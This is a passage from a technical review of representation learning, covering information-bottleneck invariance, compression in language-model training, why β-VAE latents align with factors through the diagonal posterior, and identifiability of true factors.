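A code for the blob with one latent for x and one for y has exactly the same score as a code whose latents are the two diagonals. Codes that wind the positions into a spiral, or cut the canvas into strips and number them at random, also have that score. Raising β doesn't favour the x and y code, because it penalises all four equally.

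The random numbering is consistent with the earlier observation that a VAE's noise discourages it, because the proof allows the relabelling to happen after the noise. Two positions confused in the original code are then also confused in the new one, however far apart their new numbers are. A VAE's encoder cannot produce noise that jumps between distant numbers in this way, but the exact objective allows an encoder that does.

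The Gaussian solution has the same freedom. Chechik and colleagues write it with one latent for each canonical direction and equal, independent noise on every latent. Rotating this code leaves the noise equal and independent, so at β = 0.2, two latents that each mix the 0.9 direction with the 0.6 direction score exactly as well as two latents that separate them.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, construct pairs of classifiers to show why this matters in practice. In one pair, the two networks' codes are equally good by the bottleneck's measure, but the class can be read from one code by checking whether a number is above or below ½, while the other needs a much more complicated rule.

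One response is to count only the information that a simple decoder can use. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois et al., 2020) defines the objective relative to a chosen family of decoders, so a code with tangled class boundaries scores worse than one with simple boundaries. If the family is narrow enough, this rules out the spiral and the random strips. It does not necessarily rule out the diagonals, because a linear decoder can undo a rotation as easily as read the original axes.

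The exact trade-off between the two mutual informations therefore cannot explain why a β-VAE's latents line up with factors. The cause could be some feature of the trainable version, such as independent noise on each latent, a fixed prior or the limits of the decoder. A relabelled code may need correlated noise or a different overall distribution, which would change the loss.

### Compression in ordinary training

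The networks discussed so far were trained with a penalty on information. If ordinary training compressed information without such a penalty, researchers might find a bottleneck's benefits in existing models.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017 that small feed-forward networks went through two phases during training. The layers first gained information about the labels, then slowly lost information about the inputs once the training error had levelled off. They linked the second phase to good performance on new data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the second phase depended on the activation function. It appeared with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but generally not with the more common ReLU, and networks that lacked the second phase could perform just as well on new data.

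Measurement is part of the trouble. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer that computes a fixed function of it can be infinite. A finite value then depends on how the researcher rounded the activations or added noise to them.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, took the question to language models. They used OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers also released checkpoints from the middle of training, in sizes of 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each checkpoint and estimated information in three steps:

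1. They scaled every activation vector to length one and compared it with 100 random directions, which turned the vector into a set of 100 probabilities.
2. They averaged these probabilities over all vectors in a layer and calculated the entropy of the result.
3. They repeated the calculation for vectors that shared the same current token (a word or part of a word) and subtracted the average of these entropies from the overall one.

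The difference estimates how much information the layer's activations contain about the token. The researchers made the same estimate for runs of up to four tokens and for the text that follows, which was the target. They averaged the results over layers.

The 7-billion-parameter model went through both phases. Its information about the following text rose early in training, and its information about the current token fell later, as its predictions improved more slowly. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smallest model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the ideal trade-off.

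Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They divided each model's information about the following token by its information about the current one. This ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for information about the following token alone.

These results extend the two-phase pattern to much larger networks, but "compression" here has a narrow meaning. The estimate uses 100 directions, so it cannot exceed 6.6 bits per layer, although a layer of the largest model has 5,120 numbers at each position. The highest figure for the current token in any finished open model was 15% of that maximum, or about one bit. The estimate could miss information spread finely across a layer. The ideal trade-off is also an assumption. The researchers could not compute the true limit for these models' large vocabularies, so they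 used a straight line on which each bit about the input brings one bit about the output. They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true limit.

Pythia, another open model, did not show this pattern at 6.9 billion parameters. It was still gaining information late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to its being trained on too little text.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the other side. They showed images to three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. An ideal bottleneck for such a question would carry at most one bit.

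The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to recover other facts about the image. Some probes used the model's internal activations, and others used its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens just before it answers. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. The results for the object's colour and size come from rendered scenes, and those for the presence of a person come from photographs where the question was about something else.

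| What the probe used | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| The two highest logits | 14% | 56% | 50% |
| Roughly 75 highest logits | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Roughly 500 highest logits | 85% | 87% | 92% |
| Best internal layer | 85% | 89% | 94% |

The probes recovered almost nothing else about these attributes from the two highest logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", but they recovered nearly as much from a few hundred logits as from the best layer inside the model. Some questions mentioned the object's colour or size, and the probes did better on mentioned attributes, though they also recovered others. When the researchers limited the probes to the 20 highest logits for each question, as many commercial services do, accuracy for the person fell to between 52% and 58%.

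The two studies can both be right, because Conklin and colleagues measured a change in coarse averages over training, while Fedzechkina and colleagues looked for particular facts in finished models. A network may discard much of its input and still hold far more than the current question requires. Fedzechkina and colleagues also point to the transformer's architecture, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, making it easy for information to pass through unchanged.

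If large models compress towards what predicts the text, researchers reading their activations should find fewer features unrelated to the output. The remaining features could still be mixed together, because the invariance proof applies however the compression came about. If models keep irrelevant information all the way to the logits, finding a feature is little evidence that the model used it. Fedzechkina and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which detect whether information is available, not whether it affects the answer. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

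A bottleneck could remove the leftover information, but it requires a target, and a general-purpose model doesn't have a single one. The sphere's material is irrelevant to whether the sphere is there, but the user's next question may be about that material. A bottleneck tight enough to remove this information from the whole network would prevent the model from answering.

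## Why latents line up with separate directions

An invertible relabelling of the code does not change the exact bottleneck objective. A VAE's loss also compares the codes with a fixed prior, which rules out many relabellings but does not by itself rule out the simplest one, rotating the code.

### A loss that ignores rotation

If we rotate every code in a trained VAE by the same angle and the decoder undoes the rotation before generating the images, the images do not change, so neither does the distortion. The KL term also stays the same, because a standard normal prior has the same density in every direction from the origin. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) prove this in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* but do not claim that the result is new.

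They illustrate the problem with a code for faces that has one latent each for head angle (a), skin brightness (s) and hair length (h). After one particular rotation, the first latent becomes 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h. The decoder can reconstruct faces as well as before, but none of the latents has a simple meaning any more.

The proof assumes that the encoder can output the rotated distribution, but an ordinary VAE often cannot. Suppose the noise has a spread of 0.1 in one latent and 0.5 in the other. After a 45° rotation, both latents have a spread of 0.36, and their noise has a correlation of 0.92. An encoder with a diagonal posterior cannot produce correlated noise. Rolínek and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted the diagonal posterior mainly because it is easy to compute, which is why their title includes "by Accident".

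Burgess and colleagues had already hypothesized that the diagonal posterior fixes the axes when factors need unequal precision. They conceded that a preference for smooth codes would not by itself stop the axes from rotating.

### From independent noise to orthogonal directions

Rolínek and colleagues start from a pattern that appears early in training, which they call the polarized regime. Some latents are active, with a noise variance σ² far below 1. The rest are passive: their mean stays near 0, their variance stays near 1, and the decoder ignores them. Passive latents add nothing to the KL term. For active latents, σ² is negligible next to −ln σ², so the KL term for one image becomes approximately

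$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\left(\mu_j^2 - \ln\sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

In tests on five datasets, this approximation came within 3% of the true KL term during the first tenth of training and stayed there until the end.

The next step is to split the reconstruction error in two. One part is the error that would remain if the decoder received the means without noise, and the other is the extra error that the noise causes. When the noise is small, the decoder is almost linear around the mean, and its Jacobian J describes how it behaves there. This matrix has one column for each latent, and column c_j lists how fast each pixel changes as latent j changes. The extra error is

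$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_j \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_j\,c_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2$$

The cross terms average to zero because the noise in each latent is independent.

Now suppose that the model can change only the rotation of its latents and the way it divides the noise among them. A rotation leaves the sum of the μ_j² unchanged, so keeping the KL term fixed means keeping this total fixed:

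$$\sum_j -\ln\sigma_j^2 = C$$

C works as a budget of precision. The model can make one latent more precise only by making another noisier.

The best division of the budget follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means: the average of several non-negative numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. With d active latents, this gives

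$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2 \;\ge\; d\,\Big(\prod_j \sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2\Big)^{1/d} = d\,e^{-C/d}\,\Big(\prod_j \|c_j\|\Big)^{2/d}$$

As in reverse water-filling, the minimum occurs when the noise in every latent does the same damage, so latents with a large effect get little noise.

The remaining quantity, the product of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns, depends on how the latents are rotated. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is at least the volume of the box whose edges are the columns, with equality only when the edges are at right angles. Rotating the latents changes the edges but not the volume, so the product is smallest, and the noise does the least damage, when the columns are orthogonal. Each latent then changes the picture in a direction perpendicular to the changes from the others.

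The full theorem concerns minimising the sum, over all images in a dataset, of the logarithm of the loss due to noise. It shows that every local minimum is a global minimum, and that in each one the Jacobian at every image has orthogonal columns. Rolínek and colleagues admit that the logarithm makes the argument indirect, though for a single image the result holds without it. The theorem also assumes that the rotation and noise can be optimised directly at each image, whereas training has to find them by adjusting the weights of a network. It therefore identifies a pressure towards orthogonal columns, but does not guarantee that a trained network will have them.

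The orthogonal pattern is specific to independent noise. In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, Kumar and Poole (2020) derived a similar relation between the noise and the Jacobian, and pointed out that noise with a different correlation pattern would encourage a different pattern in the decoder.

### The cost of a 45° turn

Rolínek and colleagues work through a linear decoder that turns two latents into three numbers:

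$$(x,\,y)\;\mapsto\;(4x+y,\;\;-3x+y,\;\;5x-y)$$

The column for x is (4, −3, 5), and its squared length is 50. The column for y is (1, 1, −1), and its squared length is 3. The noise term is therefore 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². This term is lowest, for a fixed budget, when the noise in y has about four times the spread of the noise in x.

They compare this decoder with one whose latents are rotated by 45°. The best possible rotation is only about 5°, because the original columns are already nearly perpendicular.

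| Decoder | Squared column lengths | Lowest noise cost (times e^(−C/2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Turned by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Best rotation | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

All three decoders can produce the same outputs. After the 45° turn, however, both latents have a large effect, so neither can tolerate much noise, and the lowest cost more than doubles. With the original decoder, the model can encode y less precisely and x more precisely. Burgess and colleagues had proposed this mechanism.

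### Removing the diagonal posterior

If independent noise causes the alignment, allowing correlated noise should remove it, even if the penalty on information stays the same. Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs on dSprites with β = 4 and five latents, some with the usual diagonal posterior and some with a full covariance matrix, which allows any correlation between the latents. Their alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares how well the best and second-best latents predict each factor. They also measured how far each decoder's Jacobian was from having orthogonal columns.

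| Model | Alignment score on dSprites | Distance from orthogonality on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Untrained random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With a full covariance matrix, the β-VAE scored little better than an autoencoder with no limit on information. An ordinary VAE, which penalizes information less but has a diagonal posterior, scored higher than the full-covariance model. The scores varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the diagonal β-VAE, and even its average of 0.33 is far from perfect alignment. The effect on the decoder was weaker on MNIST digits, where the distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with full covariance and 2.11 for a random decoder.

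In a second experiment, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also removed the diagonal posterior, but replaced it with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can turn simple noise into a much more flexible distribution. They kept the rest of the β-VAE the same and trained ten copies of each version on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with an object in a room. Their main measure was DCI disentanglement, which is high when each latent is useful for predicting only one factor. With the flow, it fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes.

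The four other scores also fell on both datasets, but one dropped only from 0.65 to 0.60 on dSprites, about half a standard deviation. DCI disentanglement varied widely among the diagonal models on 3DShapes, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a diagonal posterior does not make alignment reliable.

Simon and colleagues designed the experiment to test the rival explanation that latents line up with factors because the prior treats the latents as independent. The flow version has the same prior, and its greater flexibility should help it match that prior more closely. If independence were enough, its scores should have risen. They also point out that normalizing flows trained directly on data push their latents towards independence, but consistently failed to recover the known factors in tests. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal columns greatly improved recovery.

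Neither experiment perfectly isolates the effect of the noise, because a more flexible posterior can also change how much information the model carries and how easily it trains. But two different replacements had the same result, and the first also made the decoder's columns less orthogonal, as the proof implies. Penalizing information without restricting the shape of the noise does not seem to produce much alignment.

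### What a higher β adds

This does not make β irrelevant. With a diagonal posterior, the β-VAE still scored higher than the ordinary VAE.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, explains the role of β by treating it as noise. If the decoder's output is normal with variance s², a β-VAE has the same optimum as an ordinary VAE whose decoder has variance βs². A higher β thus tells the model to expect noisier data. The best posterior covariance Σ for an image x then satisfies

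$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top}J - (x - d(z))^{\top}H\right]$$

where d(z) is the decoder's average output, H contains its second derivatives, and the expectation runs over the codes that the encoder might output for the image. The entries of JᵀJ off the diagonal are zero exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. If Σ has to be diagonal, the model can satisfy this equation only if the expectation on the right is diagonal as well.

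A larger β makes the right-hand side smaller, which widens the posterior. Allen argues that this widening is why β helps. A narrow posterior constrains the decoder only in a small region around each code, and the regions for different images may not touch. Wide posteriors cover more of the latent space and overlap, so the decoder has to satisfy several constraints in the same place.

The equation also shows why alignment can fail. It requires only the average to be diagonal, so non-orthogonal columns at one point can cancel against those at another, or against the second-derivative term. It also does not constrain parts of the latent space that the encoder does not use.

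Allen tested the account on dSprites with ten latents and several values of β. With diagonal posteriors, alignment scores and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives broadly rose with β. With full covariance matrices, there was no clear trend. In another experiment, he lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training, and the model achieved both good alignment and sharp reconstructions.

### How strong the pull is

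For a linear VAE, it is possible to calculate how much a rotated code costs at each price. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, gives the cost of being limited to a diagonal posterior:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_j \ln P_{jj} - \ln\det P\Big], \qquad P = I + \frac{J^{\top}J}{\beta s^2}$$

Δ is in nats, and it is zero when the columns of J are orthogonal.

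Suppose that the data have two principal directions with variances v₁ and v₂, both larger than β, and that s² = 1. Start from the best linear VAE, turn its latents by 45° and refit only the noise. As β rises, the best decoder shrinks in a way that exactly cancels the β in the formula, so the cost is the same at every such price:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\sqrt{v_1v_2}}$$

The loss charges β for each nat, however, so the effect on the loss does grow with β. For variances of 16 and 4:

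| Price β | Directions the best code keeps | Cost of a 45° turn, in nats | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, raising β makes misalignment a larger part of the loss until the weaker direction drops out. After that, misalignment adds to the loss only by spreading the stronger direction over two latents, and this extra loss disappears as that direction approaches its own threshold. Kalinin finds a similar decline when the data consist of two discrete classes. When the classes are easy to tell apart, a code that separates them along a diagonal has a loss 0.28 nats higher than one that separates them along an axis. The difference is only 0.001 nats when β is so high that the code is about to merge the classes.

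Rolínek and colleagues varied β and found that the pressure towards orthogonal columns was negligible if β was too small, while the model had fewer active latents than there were factors if β was too large.

The capacity limit therefore explains which factors the code keeps and how many latents it uses, and it affects how strongly the loss penalises a rotated code. The penalty favours certain axes because the noise is independent, not because capacity is limited.

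Alignment does not even require an unusually tight limit. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied the opposite extreme, in which the decoder's noise, or equivalently β, approaches zero. They proved that a VAE with the best possible encoder then maximises the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty,

$$\sum_j \ln\|c_j\| - \ln|\det J|$$

which is the low-noise limit of Kalinin's formula. The proof requires the code to have as many dimensions as the data, which is not true of images. They checked the result by fixing a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and training only the encoder. As the noise fell, the VAE's objective approached the penalised likelihood and not the likelihood alone.

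They also trained an ordinary VAE, with β = 1, on rendered shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, each factor's correlation with its own latent was between 0.93 and 0.996. This is good evidence that a high β is not necessary, but the diagonal posterior may not fully explain the alignment. Each latent had a Beta prior chosen to match the true factors, and because such a prior is not the same in every direction, it could have helped to fix the axes. The researchers also left out shape and rotation, which they expected to cause problems.

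### Two factors with equal effects

The explanation so far relies on factors having different effects. If v₁ = v₂, the formula for a 45° turn gives ln 1 = 0. Every rotation of the code then has orthogonal columns, and a linear VAE does not favor one over another. So Allen's proof that a linear VAE recovers the independent directions of the data assumes that they all have different strengths.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this case with points spread evenly over a square and mapped linearly into three dimensions. They trained a linear β-VAE on the points, then repeated the experiment with one side of the square stretched. In the table, the values in nats come from the formula above, and the scores come from their experiments.

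| Longer side divided by shorter side | Cost of a 45° turn, in nats | Alignment score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.223 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the square, each restart produced a code at a different angle. Principal component analysis has the same problem, because a square has the same variance along every line. But when one side was 1.5 times as long as the other, a penalty of only 0.08 nats produced almost perfect alignment with the axes.

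The linear task used a β of only 0.0001, so a 45° turn adds very little to the loss. This small penalty still matters because the model can reconstruct these points almost perfectly, which leaves little else in the loss to reduce. On complex images, a model with such a low β could reduce its loss much more by improving its reconstructions than by undoing the turn.

Burgess and colleagues describe the code their β-VAE learned as disentangled, even though the blob on its square canvas looks like the same hard case. One likely reason is that their decoder was not linear. The blob's positions fill the canvas evenly, whereas the prior concentrates codes near zero. To match the two, the decoder must squeeze all the extreme values of a latent into a narrow strip at the edge of the canvas. A small step in a latent therefore moves the blob further when that latent is near zero than when it is extreme.

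As a result, the two latents have equal effects on average but unequal effects at almost every point. Suppose that a round blob takes every position on the canvas equally often and that the code matches the prior exactly. In the low-noise limit, turning this code by 45° then adds an average penalty of about 0.31 nats, which is more than the linear model's penalty when one factor is twice as strong as the other. The noise at β = 150 may be too large for this figure to be accurate, but the example shows that rotating a nonlinear code can be penalized even when its latents have equal average effects. If the positions followed a round normal distribution instead, the decoder would not need to stretch anything, and the preference for x and y would disappear.

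### Orthogonal directions and factors

The mechanism favours latents that change the image in perpendicular directions. Whether those latents match the underlying factors depends on the data. Rolínek and colleagues emphasise that a β-VAE, like principal component analysis, identifies sources of variance rather than statistically independent causes.

Reizinger and colleagues tested what happens when the true factors do not have perpendicular effects. They generated data from three known factors using a map with orthogonal columns, then added a linear distortion that made the columns less orthogonal. The VAE recovered the factors less accurately as the columns moved further from orthogonal.

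Even perpendicular effects do not guarantee one latent per factor. Kalinin describes a model that must encode both a class and a continuous property. Placing the classes one after another along the latent that already holds the continuous property can use less capacity than using a second latent. The resulting code lines up with the axes, but one latent carries both factors.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that the usual results depend heavily on the test images. They argue that in the standard datasets, the directions of greatest variance happen to coincide with the factors. To test this, they altered each image slightly, preserving the factors exactly but changing the variance a little. The leading VAE-based methods no longer produced factor-aligned codes, while a method not based on a VAE performed the same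 as before.

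## When true factors can be recovered from data alone

The diagonal posterior gives a VAE's latents definite axes, but it doesn't guarantee that those axes are the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if retraining the model from a different random start produces the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. The representation is structurally identifiable if it also matches the true factors.

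Researchers can check the first property without knowing the factors, by training a model twice. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured the average distance between the copies' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The distance was 0.219 when they allowed only pairing of the two copies' coordinates, 0.150 when they allowed rotation and rescaling of the whole space, and 0.131 when they allowed any linear map. The copies' overall layouts therefore match more closely than their individual axes. Checking the second property requires the true factors, which nobody has for text.

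### The impossibility theorem

The proof that images alone cannot distinguish the true factors from remixed ones comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z, whose joint density is the product of the separate densities p(z_i). For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, with these two properties:

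$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i, j, \qquad P(f(z)\le u) = P(z \le u) \;\text{ for all } u$$

The first property means that every new factor depends on every old one. The second means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

Two independent standard normal factors are the simplest case. Suppose that z₁ sets an object's size and z₂ its brightness, and turn them by 45°:

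$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new factors each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. As with a VAE's prior, the rotation leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new factors are also independent standard normals. All four derivatives of the new factors with respect to the old ones are 0.71 or −0.71, so each new factor depends on both old ones.

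In this second account of the data, one factor makes the object bigger and brighter, and the other makes it bigger and dimmer. A generator that undoes the rotation before drawing the object produces the same images with the same frequencies. A code with one latent for size and one for brightness is perfectly aligned under the first account and completely mixed under the second. More images would not show which account is right, because both fit the images equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even simple methods find the right answer given unlimited data.

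Uniform factors seem to escape the argument, because a square turned by 45° becomes a diamond. The proof deals with this in three steps:

1. Convert each factor to a standard normal value with the same share of the distribution below it.
2. Rotate the normal values.
3. Convert the results back to the original distribution.

For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, a 45° turn gives:

| True factors | As normal values | After the turn | Remixed factors |
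|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.5 |

Only one true factor changes between the first row and the second, but both remixed factors change. The remixed factors are still independent and uniform. The same steps work for any independent factors that have a density.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that independence is not enough to recover factors from a nonlinear mixture. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the newer theorem adds that the alternative factors are completely mixed, so no code can be aligned with all of them.

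The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Such a method needs an assumption about the model, so that training reaches a particular solution, and another about the data, so that this solution is the true one. The diagonal posterior is an assumption about the model, so the method still needs one about the data.

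### Factors that act at right angles

Simon and colleagues assume that the true factors change the data in perpendicular directions. If f is the process that generates the data, then at every point

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad\text{for } i \neq j$$

A diagonal posterior encourages the same condition in a VAE's decoder. Here the condition applies to the process that produced the data, and it rules out most of the theorem's alternative factors. For example, suppose the uniform factors in the table are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a square, and the data are these positions. The remixed factors then move the point in perpendicular directions only when it lies on one of the square's diagonals.

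The second premise is either that the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, or that they have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur. Simon and colleagues prove that, with either version, the data determine the factors up to their order and a relabelling of each factor's own scale. They also give examples of what goes wrong without these premises.

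If right angles were the only requirement, the pixels themselves could count as factors. Changing one pixel is perpendicular to changing another, so a model could use the identity map as its generator and put all the structure of the images into the dependence between pixels. It would fit any dataset without explaining anything. Both versions of the second premise rule this out, because pixels in real images depend on one another and most combinations of pixel values never occur.

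The position of a ball on a field shows a less obvious ambiguity. It can be given as x and y, or as a distance from the centre and an angle. Both descriptions satisfy the first premise, because moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre. On a rectangular field, x and y can take every combination of values, but the ball can reach the greatest distances only in the direction of the corners, so only x and y satisfy the second premise. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, only distance and angle can take every combination, so only they satisfy it. Which factors count as true therefore depends on which situations the dataset contains.

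The restriction on normal factors is needed because of the 45° turn. If size and brightness are standard normal and have equally strong, perpendicular effects, the turned factors are also independent and have perpendicular effects. Turning uniform factors makes them dependent, because their square of possible values becomes a diamond, where an extreme value of one factor forces the other to the middle of its range. The restriction is sometimes stricter than necessary. If two normal factors have unequal effects, the effects of the turned factors are no longer perpendicular, so principal component analysis can tell the original factors apart.

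The proof for bounded factors starts at the edges of the data and works inwards. Suppose two sets of factors satisfy the premises, with every factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The map from one set to the other then takes a box onto itself, so it must send edges to edges and corners to corners. Moving along an edge changes only one factor in each set, so those two factors correspond along that edge.

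Extending this alignment to the interior requires two more conditions. First, the generator must be analytic, which means that its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Second, varying several factors together must not reveal any misalignment between the two sets that varying them one at a time would miss. These are strong conditions, since they allow what happens at a single corner to determine the alignment throughout the box.

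Simon and colleagues defend the right angles and the condition on joint variation as part of the definition of a separate factor, not as properties to check in each dataset. By this definition, size and brightness are not separate factors if they don't act at right angles. This position is coherent but less useful to a researcher who wants to recover size and brightness in particular. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies only without such assumptions, although the paper presents the result as a challenge to that view.

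### The test on 720 models

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. For half the flows, the factors were independent. For the other half, a random network made the factors dependent, and the researchers mixed in a uniform distribution, typically a quarter of the total, so that every combination could occur. One family of data generators preserved all angles, and the other preserved only the right angles between factors. In each setting, the researchers trained 30 flows with a penalty on non-perpendicular directions and 30 without it.

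All the flows fitted the data about equally well. With the penalty, they often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. With six independent factors, the average correlation between a factor and its matching latent was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it, compared with 0.82 for a VAE.

Recovery was worse with nine factors. In most failures, the learned space had folded onto itself. An extra loss that kept points within the expected range made this less likely, but it required some knowledge of the range. The penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

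The data satisfied the premises by construction, so the experiment supports the mathematics but cannot show how often real data satisfy them. The uniform component was also large, whereas in natural data some combinations may be possible but so rare that the training set contains none. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated, although a heated room on a mountain breaks the pattern. A dataset without such rooms would not satisfy the premise.

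Concepts in language fit these premises poorly. Many combinations are impossible because some concepts apply only when others do. For example, a sentence without a verb has no tense. Concepts such as topic and tone are not independent either. The requirement that at most one factor be normally distributed is probably the easiest to meet, since the distribution of a concept absent from most text is far from normal.

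The proof requires exact right angles, which the features in a large model's activations may not have. A space with 5,000 dimensions has room for at most 5,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, they can't all be perpendicular. Many more directions could be nearly perpendicular, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

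### Equal steps and equal changes

A stronger assumption, local isometry, also requires that equal small steps in any factor change the data by equal amounts, up to one overall scale. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a white square that slides across a black canvas. A small step to the right turns on a strip of pixels at the square's right edge and turns off an equal strip at its left edge, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is.

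If the generator and the decoder both preserve distances, and the reconstruction is perfect, the code can differ from the factors only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Independent component analysis can then find the right rotation if the factors are independent and not normally distributed. It searches for directions in which the code's distribution is least normal, because mixtures tend to look more normal than the quantities they mix. Nelson and colleagues proved a version of this result for cases where distances are only approximately preserved, with some error in the recovered factors.

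Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders without penalizing information, tuned only a penalty on large weights, and applied ICA to the resulting codes. Averaged over four image datasets, a score for how far each latent encodes a single factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. These are best-case figures because the models were selected using the true factors. Still, the results suggest that a capacity limit is only one of several ways to get aligned latents on such data.

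In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) object that even simple scenes violate local isometry. Changing an object's hue alters every pixel it covers, while changing its size alters only a thin band around its boundary. The overall change in an image grows with the square root of the number of pixels affected. If the object becomes four times as wide, a step in hue therefore changes the image four times as much, but a step in size only twice as much. No fixed choice of units can make the two steps equal for both small and large objects. Measurements on rendered images closely matched these predictions.

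This objection doesn't apply to the weaker premise of right angles, because that premise allows a factor's effect to vary in strength. But hue causes a second problem for both approaches. Hue is circular, with no smallest or largest value, so it cannot form the side of a box, and a latent that runs along a line has to cut the circle somewhere. In a β-VAE that Gupta and colleagues trained on images varying in hue and size, the latent most closely related to hue covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image. The best single latent removed 67% of the uncertainty about hue.

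The researchers' own method, FactoMap, learns a grid of typical images that wraps around for hue and widens as the object grows. Its hue coordinate removed 89% of the uncertainty, but its size coordinate removed 78%, compared with 87% for the β-VAE's. The researchers had to supply the grid's shape in advance and studied only two factors at a time.

In language, equal steps are hard even to define. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning or barely change it, depending on the context, and some concepts, such as days of the week, are cyclic like hue. For the two copies of Pythia, ICA reduced the distance from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement the best rotation achieved, compared with 59% for a pair of image autoencoders. Even a perfect match between copies would show only that the axes are stable.

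There is some evidence that ICA finds useful axes outside synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues applied it to a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells, then trained classifiers to detect whether an experiment had altered a particular gene. For all six genes, the classifiers did better with the ICA axes than with randomly rotated ones. The gain over principal component axes was smaller, and negligible for one gene.

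### Jumps in the distribution

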